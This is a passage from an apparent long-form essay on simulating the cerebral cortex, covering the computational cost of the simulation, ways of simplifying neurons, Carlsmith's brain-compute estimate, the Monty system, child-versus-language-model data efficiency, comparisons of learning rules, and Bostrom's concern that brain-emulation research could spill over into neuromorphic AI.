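| Arithmetic (FLOP/s) | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Experience | 100 minutes, as for the digits | 2 months | 20 years |
| Training time | 5 minutes | 3 days | 1 year |

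At this speed, memory traffic is a tighter limit than capacity. About 24,000 H100s could store the human-sized cortex, but handling the traffic would take about 73,000, even with each running at its full rated speed of 3.35 terabytes a second. Scattered access is much slower. If it reached a fifth of the rated speed, the human-sized cortex would need more than 350,000 H100s. The mouse-sized cortex would need about 200 on the same assumption, which a well-funded laboratory could afford.

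The machine would also have to finish each 0.1-millisecond step in five microseconds, including delivering any messages that can't be delayed. It would have to send a separate learning signal to each neuron if the rule requires one, and keep the circuit stable throughout training.

A cortex simulated at 20 times natural speed must also receive its experience 20 times faster. A simulated body and world could run at that speed, given additional computing power, and recorded video could be played at that speed. A physical robot can't operate that fast, so a cortex that learned by controlling one would need the full twenty years.

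## How much biological detail could be dropped

Better hardware has made the cortex much easier to simulate, but simplifying its neurons can help even more. A neuron with 200 compartments takes 5,000 to 50,000 times as much arithmetic as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The largest gains may therefore come from finding an equivalent of the circuit that needs less computation, if it still learns as well.

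To show that a detail can be dropped, a builder would have to remove it, retrain the circuit from random weights, and find that it learns just as much. Most of the available evidence is weaker, because it shows only whether a simplified neuron fires at the same moments as a detailed one. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, and they disagreed about who has the burden of proof. Some accepted simple models until someone showed that more detail was necessary, while others assumed the full biology was needed until someone showed that a detail could be left out.

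### Replacing a neuron with a small network

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how complicated a neuron is by training an artificial network to imitate it. They used a detailed model of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell, with 12 ion channels in each compartment of its dendrites. They sent random spikes to excitatory and inhibitory synapses all over the dendrites and recorded the response. They then trained the network to predict, from the same input, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

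A network with a single hidden unit was enough to reproduce a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. The pyramidal cell needed seven layers, each 128 units wide. (The version published in 2021 gives a range of five to eight layers.) The seven-layer network accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage. It also gave a higher score to a millisecond in which the cell fired than to one in which it didn't in 99.1 per cent of such pairs.

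That is a close match, but simulating a circuit might require a closer one. A neuron that fires once a second is silent for the other 999 milliseconds, so adding false spikes in 0.1 per cent of those silent milliseconds would roughly double its output. In a circuit full of loops, the extra spikes would set off others.

Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which pass current only if transmitter arrives while the local voltage is already raised. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on activity at nearby synapses. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units matched the reduced model equally well.

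The number of layers also depends on what the network has to match. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel needed only two layers in 2003 to predict a pyramidal cell's average firing rate. Beniaguev and colleagues stress that seven layers is only an upper limit, because a different kind of network might do the same job with fewer.

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a stand-in for a neuron that works more like a real one. It keeps a handful of memory values that fade at different speeds. At each step it adds up the inputs on each dendritic branch and passes the totals through a small network, which updates the memory. The table shows how many parameters each design needed to predict the same cell's spikes about equally well. The last column gives a rough estimate of the computation needed for the 16 billion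 neurons of the human cortex, at two operations per parameter per millisecond.

| Stand-in for one neuron | Parameters | Human cortex in real time (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 10 million | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Leaky-memory neuron | 53,000 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Leaky-memory neuron with branches | 8,100 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The estimate falls about a thousandfold from the first row to the last, although the neuron is the same throughout, so the first network's size greatly overstated the neuron's complexity. Even the last row requires about 160 times as much computation as a cortex made of point neurons with event-driven synapses. The figures may also be too low for human neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compared one human and one rat cell from layer 2/3,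 and networks of every depth tested predicted the human cell less accurately.

Neural networks can also stand in for detailed models of inhibitory cells. Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, trained one network for each of the PV, SST and VIP types, using detailed models of 37 human cells. On a graphics card, the networks produced voltage traces up to 3,640 times faster than the usual solver, which computed them one at a time. The networks' voltages differed from the detailed models' by 2 to 3 per cent, while the detailed models' differed from recordings of real cells by 13 to 24 per cent. Imitating the detailed models more exactly would therefore gain little until those models improve.

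However, the only input in these tests was a steady current, so they don't show how the stand-ins would handle input from thousands of synapses. Real neurons also respond differently to the same input from one trial to the next. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) points out that near the firing threshold, a neuron fires on some trials and stays silent on others, which a stand-in that always gives the same response can't capture. The paper's model draws a response at random and reproduces both outcomes.

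Researchers have aimed to use such networks to simulate large circuits since at least *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*. The stand-in network in that paper also captures how NMDA receptors boost two inputs that arrive close together.

### Why matching spikes isn't enough for learning

The detailed neuron in these experiments had synapses of fixed strength. Beniaguev and colleagues propose that when learning changes a synapse, only the stand-in's first layer should change, because the later layers represent the cell's fixed physics. If a synapse became 50 per cent stronger, for example, a program could multiply that input by 1.5. But the network was trained only with the original strengths, so its predictions could get worse as thousands of synapses moved away from them.

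Working out when a synapse should change at all is harder. The biological rules depend on calcium at the synapse, activity at neighbouring synapses and plateau potentials in the dendrite, whereas the stand-in predicts only what happens at the cell body. For example, ten neighbouring synapses far out on the apical dendrite might strengthen one another without making the cell fire. A stand-in could correctly predict that the cell doesn't fire and still lack the information needed to calculate how those synapses change.

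NMDA receptors are the clearest example of a detail that is dangerous to drop. A neuron is far easier to imitate without them, but they are a main route for the calcium that triggers long-term potentiation. In 1986 Richard Morris and colleagues gave rats a drug that blocks these receptors, and the rats had trouble learning where a platform was hidden in a pool of water. In Beniaguev and colleagues' model, removing the receptors also left the inputs at the top of the apical dendrite with almost no influence on firing. In several theories of credit assignment, those inputs deliver the teaching signal.

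A better stand-in would predict both the spikes and the calcium at each synapse, and would be trained on neurons with many different combinations of synaptic strengths. The cell in these experiments had 1,278 inputs, so the stand-in might have to produce more than a thousand values every millisecond instead of two, which would reduce the amount of computation saved. The right test would give the detailed neuron and the stand-in the same learning rule and the same hours of simulated input, then compare their synapses at the end.

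Some networks of complex neurons have learned tasks from scratch, though not by the cortex's rules. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) connected leaky-memory neurons into networks and asked how many neurons should share a fixed number of parameters, given that having more neurons meant making each one simpler. The networks learned either to add two spoken digits, encoded as spikes, or to predict the next character in Wikipedia articles.

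Neurons of intermediate complexity did best on both tasks. On Wikipedia, when the budget for the main layer quadrupled, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25. The pattern also held when the limit was the amount of arithmetic or computing time. So reducing every neuron to a point may require so many more neurons that it saves nothing. But an outside algorithm trained all the parameters, including those that represent each neuron's physics. The 2023 paper warns against using networks trained this way to draw conclusions about how real neurons learn.

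### Carlsmith's estimate for the whole brain

One can estimate how much computation it would take to do what the brain does by any method, rather than simplifying the brain one part at a time. Carlsmith used four approaches to investigate this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to forecast when advanced AI might arrive.

The method he trusts most counts the events that seem to matter, which are spikes arriving at synapses. There are 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving perhaps 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and each spike might need 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

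Another method is to take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scale up the computing power that job needs. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes about 10⁹ calculations a second and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such figures less weight, since the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex computes.

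Another method derives an upper limit from physics. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Converting this to a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that the brain erases at least one bit for every operation a computer would need to match it. The last method compares the traffic between neurons with the traffic in computers of known speed. AI Impacts, a research group, used it to estimate 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith did not check the method closely.

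He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives a less than 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These are personal judgements, and he says the numbers "should be held lightly".

His central figure is about 10,000 times lower than the roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP/s needed for the detailed simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues describe. Most of that gap comes from how often the simulation updates its synapses, so it does not show that the brain's algorithm is 10,000 times simpler than its biology. If each synapse were updated only when a spike arrived, at one spike a second, the synapses would need only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

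The rest of the gap comes from the neurons. Five-compartment neurons alone would need about 400 times Carlsmith's central figure, so that figure can't include them. He can leave them out because he asks only for the same performance, not the same internal causes. His estimate therefore assumes that most dendritic detail is dispensable, so it can't be evidence for that.

Carlsmith's estimate also doesn't cover how to build the system. He assumes that memory and communication are plentiful, although they limit cortical simulations more than arithmetic does. He also leaves open how hard it would be to create the right software. For a generic cortex, that means leaving out learning, the hardest part of building the system.

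### Replacing a column with a network

A bolder simplification would replace a whole microcolumn, about 100 neurons, with one small artificial network. In an informal version of the proposal, each network would be a transformer with 10,000 to 100,000 parameters, connected to the others in the pattern anatomists have found between real columns. The hope is that this would keep 80 to 90 per cent of the cortex's capacity, but that figure is an untested guess.

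To make the stand-ins, a builder would simulate a column in detail, feed it many patterns of input, and train the small network to give the same output, a method called distillation. About 160 million such columns would fit in the human cortex, and running them all once every millisecond would take 3 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That is more arithmetic than event-driven point neurons need, but the stand-ins would save memory, because a hundred neurons in the Potjans–Diesmann circuit have nearly 400,000 local synapses. Their regular computation would also suit graphics processors, which are much faster at multiplying matrices than at processing scattered spikes.

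The connections between distant areas might be easier to reproduce than the columns. Burke Rosen and Eric Halgren estimated in 2022 that a typical pair of areas in the same human hemisphere is linked by only about 6,200 axons. If so, the stand-ins for one area would need to reproduce relatively few signals to any other area.

The training data is a harder problem, because a column in a working brain receives input from other columns that have already learned, and a builder can't record that input until the whole simulated cortex works. Random input, like the spikes Beniaguev and colleagues used, may never put the column into the states that matter. It is also doubtful that a microcolumn is a natural unit to copy. In 2005 Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed half a century of research on cortical columns and concluded that the columns had no known function.

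Even a perfect copy would capture a column at only one moment. If its parameters stayed fixed, the copy couldn't learn. Training it further by backpropagation would let it learn, but the result would be an ordinary artificial network arranged like a cortex. To learn the way the cortex does, the copy would have to imitate how the column changes with experience, so the detailed model it is trained to imitate would first need correct plasticity rules.

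### Keeping only a theory of the column

The Thousand Brains Project, led by the neuroscience entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins and his colleagues, drops neurons altogether. Hawkins theorizes that every cortical column learns complete models of objects by recording what it senses at each location as the eye or finger moves. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) turns the column into software called a learning module. The first system built from these modules is called Monty.

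Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator. Monty's camera covers only a small patch of an object at a time and also measures depth. Monty extracts a location, the surface's orientation and curvature, and the colour from the centre of the patch. To learn an object, it moves over the surface and stores these features as points in a three-dimensional map.

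To recognise an object, Monty keeps a long list of hypotheses, each consisting of an object, a rotation and a location x on its map. When the sensor moves by v, each hypothesis with rotation R updates its location:

x ← x + R⁻¹v.

Monty then compares what it senses with what the map has stored near x, and raises or lowers the evidence for that hypothesis. A mismatch in shape lowers the evidence, but a mismatch in colour doesn't. Monty can also choose where to look next. If the evidence fits both a mug and a soup can, it moves to where the handle should be.

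| Test condition | Objects recognised |
|---|---|
| Rotations used in training | 98.6% |
| The same, with noisy sensors | 95.1% |
| New random rotations | 93.0% |
| Noise, new rotations and every surface turned blue | 73.1% |

Guessing would be right about 1.3 per cent of the time. After training on only 14 views of each object, Monty's estimate of an object's orientation at new rotations was typically off by 4.5 degrees. Leadholm and colleagues also report that Monty compares well with vision transformers, a standard type of image network, in how quickly it learns, how well it keeps old knowledge and how much computation it needs.

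The task suited the method, though. Each object appeared alone, and the experimenters supplied its identity and orientation during training. These labels remove most of the credit assignment problem because they specify which map Monty should update. They also protect old knowledge, since each new object gets its own map. A cortex has to store overlapping knowledge in shared synapses, without labels for where each memory belongs. Monty can in principle learn without labels, but these experiments didn't test that or include rewards, clutter or language. Hawkins's theory also extends to abstract ideas such as mathematics, which are very different from the object recognition tested here.

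Leadholm and colleagues say they weren't aiming for biological realism in the details. Monty's basic learning step is to attach a feature to a location, which they call "the simplest possible form of Hebbian learning". Any program does the same when it adds an entry to a table. If Monty improves, that will be good evidence that maps and movement are a useful way to learn about objects, but weak evidence that cortical columns learn that way.

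### Lower cost, weaker evidence

Each step from detailed neurons to Monty saves computation but removes something the cortex might depend on. With leaky-memory neurons, a builder could still claim to be running the cortex's wiring, and its learning rules if someone can fit them in. With a network for each column, the builder keeps the large-scale wiring and little else. With Monty, the builder keeps only a theory of how the cortex works, which may be wrong. If any of these systems learned to plan a journey or hold a conversation, a sceptic could fairly say that the engineers had invented a new method along the way.

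Keeping all the detail avoids that objection, but the simulation might be too slow to learn anything in a reasonable time. If it succeeded, its builders wouldn't know which of its thousands of features had mattered.

A builder could reduce the conflict by testing simplifications on a small scale. One square millimetre of cortex is small enough to simulate in some detail, so the builder could train a detailed patch and a simplified one on the same experience, and drop a feature only if both learned the same things at about the same rate. The builder could then scale the simplified version up to a whole cortex. A feature with no effect in one patch might still matter when thousands of patches work together.

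Nobody can run that comparison properly yet, because it needs a detailed patch that learns a demanding task by the cortex's own learning rules. The visual cortex model that Chen, Scherr and Maass trained comes closest, but it learned by backpropagation, so the fact that it still worked with simpler neurons doesn't show which kinds of neuron the cortex's rules need.

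## What success or failure would show about AI

We already know from people that a cortex can learn broadly when it has the rest of a brain, a body and a childhood. A working simulation would show, more specifically, that the parts its builders programmed are enough for broad learning. To meet that standard, it should learn a series of tasks its builders hadn't planned for, without forgetting the earlier ones.

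### What success would prove

If a simulated cortex did this by its own learning rules, the circuit and those rules would be sufficient, given the inputs and supporting systems the builders supplied. Any biology they left out would be unnecessary for learning at that level.

Success would also put an upper limit on the computation that general learning needs. A human-sized learner built from Potjans–Diesmann circuits would take roughly 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in real time, so twenty years of experience would take

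1.9 × 10¹⁷ × 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

If the simulated cortex learned as much as a person, general learning could not require more computation than the simulation used, though a better algorithm might need far less. Unlike Carlsmith's estimate, this limit would include the computation used for learning, but only within the cortex. It would exclude the computation used to simulate the body and world, and the search that produced the circuit, which evolution carried out over hundreds of millions of years.

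Success wouldn't show that general learning requires a cortex, and language models are already strong evidence that it doesn't. By late 2026 they could converse on almost any subject, write large programs and prove new results in mathematics. They have no cortical layers or separate inhibitory cells, hardly any use spikes, and they learn by backpropagation.

Language models needed vastly more text than any child hears, so the cortex's design might still be necessary for learning so much from so little. The models also depend indirectly on human cortexes, because they learned from text that people wrote. This is a weaker reason to think the design is necessary, since children also learn from what other people say and the models themselves work without a cortex.

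### What failure would leave open

A failed simulation would show that the model lacked something, but not what it lacked. It could not show that cortical learning doesn't work, because cortical learning works in people.

Even if the wiring is right, success also depends on the learning rules, the supporting brain systems, the inputs and the training time. If each of these four independently has a 70 per cent chance of being good enough, the whole system has a 24 per cent chance of working (0.7⁴). A failure would then raise the probability that the learning rules are wrong from 30 per cent to only 39 per cent (0.3/0.76).

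To separate the effects of the circuit from those of the learning rules, the builders could train two copies of the cortical circuit and two of an ordinary network of similar size, using the cortex's rules for one copy of each and backpropagation for the other. All four systems would get the same experience, body and supporting programs. In the table, "learns" means that a system does clearly better than the same system with its main network frozen. This comparison is needed because a trained readout can make an untrained circuit look capable.

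| Cortical circuit, cortical rules | Cortical circuit, backpropagation | Ordinary network, cortical rules | Ordinary network, backpropagation | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns | Learns | Fails | Learns | The rules work, but need the cortical circuit |
| Learns | Learns | Learns | Learns | The rules work, with or without the circuit |
| Fails | Learns | Fails | Learns | The rules are wrong or incomplete |
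| Fails | Fails | Learns | Learns | The model of the circuit is wrong |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | The inputs, supporting systems or training time fall short |

Backpropagation through time needs too much memory for long runs, so the builders would have to make this comparison on short tasks and small patches of cortex. They could therefore miss faults that appear only after months of learning.

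If all four systems failed, the kind of mistakes they made could point to a missing brain system. A cortex without a fast memory should fail roughly as Henry Molaison did, learning skills over many trials but forgetting single events. If adding a model hippocampus fixed those errors and no others, that would be fairly strong evidence that the missing memory had caused them. The builders could also remove parts from a system that worked. Any part it could still learn without would be unnecessary for the tasks tested. But one part can sometimes compensate for the loss of another, so the builders would also have to remove parts in pairs.

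Researchers could test the inputs by giving them to an established learning method. If that method also learned nothing useful from the robot's camera, the camera would be the likely problem. They could also replay one robot's recorded experience to a second robot that can't act, as Held and Hein in effect did with kittens. If only the first robot learned, the cortex would need to control its own experience to learn.

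Too little training is the hardest explanation to rule out. A score that is still rising suggests the run was too short, but a flat score doesn't prove that more training wouldn't help. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) tracked how well small language models formed the past tense of invented verbs. Scores stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to rise. Someone who stopped at 10 million words might have concluded that the models couldn't learn the rule.

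### Words heard and words read

Those models came from BabyLM, an annual contest to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in its smaller category. The limits roughly match what children hear. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) estimates that children hear 100,000 to a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by age three. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the total at about 50 million by age five, an age at which several studies find that children handle grammar much as adults do. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a figure of 100 million words by age 13, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million by college age.

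Large language models often train on 10¹² to 10¹³ words, according to *Baby Scale* (2026). That is 20,000 to 200,000 times as many as a five-year-old has heard.

These models also know far more than a five-year-old, including law and chemistry, so a fair comparison has to use the same ability for both. Grammar is the easiest ability to compare. The usual test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and people score about 90 per cent.

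In *Reading Without a Reader*, Pythia-410m, an ordinary model, scored 80.5 per cent after training on about 230 billion words. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-BERT, the best model in their review, scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. If the two tests are comparable, GPT-BERT reached the same level with about 23,000 times less text. GPT-BERT also learned by backpropagation, so most of the gap on this test came from how engineers had trained the models, and closing it didn't require a cortical learning rule.

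However, GPT-BERT had advantages that a child lacks. It trained on the same text many times, and about a third of that text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-like passages written by a larger language model. Through these passages, GPT-BERT could have learned some of what the larger model had learned from its own enormous training set.

Small models do much worse on the constructions that linguists consider hardest to learn from examples. One is turning "the boy who is smiling is happy" into "is the boy who is smiling happy?", which requires moving the second "is" and not the first. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on a set of such constructions and hardly beat chance on questions like this one. Training on 50 million words didn't help with the questions. Charpentier and colleagues also cite evidence that models trained on 100 million words fall well short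 of children at understanding what a speaker implies.

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* finds that children also get faster at learning words as they hear more, but language models don't, even when they train on speech addressed to children. Large models can learn quickly from a few examples in a prompt, but Charpentier and colleagues note that the internal mechanism for this develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is at least 19 times the contest's upper limit, assuming 1.3 tokens per word.

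A simulated cortex that mastered grammar and conversation from 50 million words would do something no published language model has done. To attribute this to its circuit or learning rules, its builders would have to show that an ordinary network given the same experience couldn't match it.

### Evolution, sight and touch

Evolution shaped the child's brain before the child heard any words, so counting only those words may be unfair to language models. But the genome is far too small to hold anything like a trained model's weights, which take up 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. Evolution could have passed on a good circuit, good learning rules and some helpful biases, which are closer to the engineers' choice of design than to the text a model reads. People also learn to read and do algebra, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared the brain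 for them specifically.

This reply would encourage anyone who wants to copy the cortex, unless children's efficiency comes from fine wiring or inborn drives that the copy would lack. Noam Chomsky argued that children must have inborn constraints specific to language, since what they hear is consistent with endless grammars. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the small models neither prove nor refute this. The models haven't learned enough to show that such constraints are unnecessary, and their failures could have causes other than the lack of these constraints.

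Children also see, touch and act. If each eye sends the brain about a megabyte a second, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day receives about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data in five years. A model trained on ten trillion words of text receives about 6 × 10¹³ bytes. By this measure the child gets more data, though most of it is repetitive, since the two eyes see nearly the same scene and it changes little from moment to moment. Blind children also learn language well, as Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described in 1985, so sight can't be the main reason children need fewer words than models, though touch, action and conversation might be.

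Adding pictures or feedback has produced poor results so far in the BabyLM contest. In 2025 the best model that learned from pictures and text scored 55.8 on the language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the best text-only model. The best model that learned with feedback from a larger model scored 54.4. Neither result is much evidence about how children learn. Captioned photographs from the web are very different from what a baby sees while handling a cup, and half the words in the picture category were captions. The contest also supplied image features from a fixed network, which may have held the models back.

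Using text closer to what children hear hasn't closed the gap either. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on 4.3 million words of family conversation got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. They suggest that children either learn differently from these models or use something in speech that the models can't detect, such as who is talking. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) kept the total at 100,000 words and varied how many children's homes the speech came from. Speech from more homes made models better at predicting new speech but had no clear effect on grammar.

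A direct test would train a simulated cortex and an ordinary network on the same experience, including sight and sound. If only the simulated cortex learned like a child, the gap between children and language models would come from the learning system itself. If both did, most of the gap would come from the experience that language models lack.

### Whether backpropagation's success says anything about the cortex

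O'Reilly argues that backpropagation's unmatched record in AI is a reason to expect something like it in the cortex. He calls this "essentially an open-and-shut case" and suggests that following gradients may be a uniquely efficient way to search a huge number of possible settings.

The argument has some force, since any brain that learns complicated skills must solve credit assignment somehow. But engineers have spent decades adapting their networks and chips to backpropagation, so the lack of a rival partly reflects where they have looked. The claim that the cortex "approximates the gradient" can also mean very little. When the weights change by small amounts Δw, the loss changes by about

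ΔL ≈ Σ (∂L/∂w) Δw.

For the loss to fall, this sum must be negative, so the changes must point within 90 degrees of the direction gradient descent would take. Any rule that improves performance in small steps, even blind trial and error, meets this condition on average.

The size of the angle is more informative because, for steps of equal length, the improvement is proportional to the angle's cosine. A rule that is off by 60 degrees improves half as fast as gradient descent, and one off by 84 degrees about a tenth as fast. Nobody has measured this angle in a living cortex, because that would require knowing both the loss and how every synapse affects it. The formula doesn't cover large, sudden changes, such as those that follow a plateau potential.

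### Similar responses and different learning

Neuroscientists can measure whether a trained network responds to pictures as a brain does. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared four learning rules this way: backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity. It used each rule to train the same small convolutional network on 8,000 images, with five random starts per rule. It then compared the networks' responses with brain scans of three people looking at 720 pictures of objects.

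The method, representational similarity analysis, first computes a dissimilarity for every pair of pictures,

dᵢⱼ = 1 − r(pattern i, pattern j),

where r is the correlation between the two patterns of activity. With 720 pictures there are 258,840 pairs. The computer makes one list of dissimilarities for a brain area and another for the network, then measures how closely the two lists agree in rank order. Perfect agreement would score 1.

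The untrained networks scored about 0.1 for similarity to the primary visual cortex. One pass through the images with backpropagation cut the score from 0.102 to 0.011. After 40 passes, backpropagation scored 0.022, predictive coding 0.064 and spike-timing-dependent plasticity 0.059. Leutenegger concluded in May 2026 that backpropagation reduces similarity to the early visual cortex the most and that local learning rules preserve more of it.

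That conclusion was wrong, and Leutenegger withdrew it in August. A software fault had made the networks trained with predictive coding and spike timing rescale their activity separately for each batch of pictures, which hid the drift the study was measuring. With the fault fixed, predictive coding lost more similarity than backpropagation (0.040 against 0.031), and spike timing lost the least (0.018). The new ranking is still little evidence about the rules, because the predictive coding network's first layer had changed by only about 2 per cent and its third not at all, so its score may have fallen for reasons unrelated to learning.

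Later work cast doubt on whether training makes networks less similar to the brain at all. The networks had been trained on images 32 pixels wide, but the comparison used images 224 pixels wide. In Leutenegger's *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), the untrained network scored 0.030 higher than the one trained with backpropagation at 224 pixels, but the two were level at 32 pixels. The average brightness of each image matched the brain data as well as the untrained network did (0.054 against 0.053).

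Leutenegger's *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (November 2026) compared the two kinds of network using 28 reasonable analyses of the same scans. The untrained network was clearly ahead in five, the trained one in nine, and neither in the other 14. Even the effect of image size largely disappeared in some of these analyses. When Leutenegger fitted a model to predict the brain's responses from each network's activity, the trained network did better, in these scans and in a second set from eight people. But simple maps of brightness and contrast predicted the responses better than any of the networks.

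A result from a later visual area, which responds to objects, has held up better. There, the network trained by backpropagation scored about 0.011 higher than the untrained one in similarity to the brain, and it stayed ahead in every variation of the analysis, though often not by a clear margin. Leutenegger's *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports no reliable difference among the four trained networks in this area, even though their accuracy at classifying images ranged from 38.8 per cent for feedback alignment to 75.0 per cent for backpropagation. Similarity to the brain could therefore be weak evidence that a network had been trained, but not of which learning rule was used.

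The accuracy scores also need a better control. Predictive coding and spike timing reached about 57 per cent, but backpropagation trained the final layers that turned their features into answers. The untrained network scored 10 per cent, which is chance, because its final layers were untrained too. A network with random features and trained final layers would probably score far higher than 10 per cent, and only the improvement over that network's score would show how much the local rules contributed.

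Similar responses don't prove similar learning, because different learning rules can reach the same solution when the images and the task favour it. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a program that learns a compact code for natural images develops edge detectors like those in the primary visual cortex, without labels or a task. Networks trained by backpropagation to name objects also develop edge detectors. These detectors reflect the structure of natural images, which are full of edges.

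To identify a learning rule, researchers have to observe or disturb learning while it happens. Two rules that lead to the same final state may predict different changes during learning, as backpropagation and prospective configuration do in the example of the bear. Francioni and colleagues' experiment was informative because they recorded from dendrites while the mice were learning.

### Whether prediction is explanation

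Neuroscientists disagree about how much models that predict brain activity can explain. The dispute has intensified because Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others are building foundation models of the brain, which are large networks trained on recordings of neural activity. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the approach. In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether such models will help to explain the brain, and whether an explanation must include the body.

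Neural foundation models can learn from several animals at once. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* takes this as a hopeful sign that different brains build their activity from shared elements, much as writers share an alphabet and a grammar. That would be a real discovery about neural activity, but it wouldn't reveal how synapses produced the shared elements.

Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, is more sceptical. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," she told The Brown Daily Herald in *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* similarly argues that AI models can predict but can't yet explain. It draws on work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. The network predicted the orbits well, but when they adapted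 it to calculate the forces between the bodies, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity.

A simulated cortex would be open to some of the same criticism, because nobody could read off what its billions of learned weights mean. Its large advantage over a network that only predicts recordings is that its parts would correspond to parts of the brain. Researchers could silence its somatostatin cells or change one learning rule, then check whether the same intervention has the same effect in an animal. A model that correctly predicted the effects of many such interventions would explain something about cortical learning, even if its weights remained unreadable.

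The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that brains evolved together with bodies and that the body inevitably shapes what the brain does. If that is right, the failure of a simulated cortex without a body would be weak evidence against its learning rules.

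## Whether this route could compete with existing AI or speed it up

A cortical learner could compete with language models. While building it, its developers might also discover something that AI developers could use directly in their own systems. People who study the risks of brain emulation have worried about this borrowing for more than a decade.

### The spillover argument

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that a push to emulate the brain might instead produce "neuromorphic" AI, which would mimic some of the cortex's organisation without being accurate enough to count as an emulation. He was more definite in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, where he expected emulation work to "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a distorted copy of a person.

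Emulating a person's brain takes a scan of that brain as well as general knowledge of how neurons compute and learn. A developer who just wants a capable AI needs only the general knowledge, and can ignore any part of it that doesn't help. This knowledge will probably accumulate piece by piece, and AI companies have the money to exploit each piece. They should therefore be able to build something useful before anyone completes an emulation.

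All this assumes that a partial understanding of the brain is enough. Bostrom thought programmers might learn its basic principles without getting the messy biological details right. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* says the danger arises when anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems have been solved.

The lower end of that range looks too low. Neuroscientists have had Hebb's rule since 1949 and a reasonable sketch of the cortical circuit since 1989, and no leading language model learns by either. Knowing most of a learning algorithm may be of little use if its parts depend on one another, though engineers can sometimes use one part and design the rest themselves.

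Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) suggest in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, though they call this one of their weaker predictions. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes doubts that anyone could upload a person without first reverse-engineering the brain. If he is right, the knowledge that AI developers want will always come before emulation. Bostrom would still worry after a successful emulation, because he expected a second transition, from emulations to a more powerful artificial form of intelligence.

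People building a generic cortex are already trying to make neuromorphic AI, so their work doesn't need to spill over into it. Bostrom's other objection, that the makers of neuromorphic AI could succeed without fully understanding what they had built, applies directly to a generic cortex.

### What AI has borrowed so far

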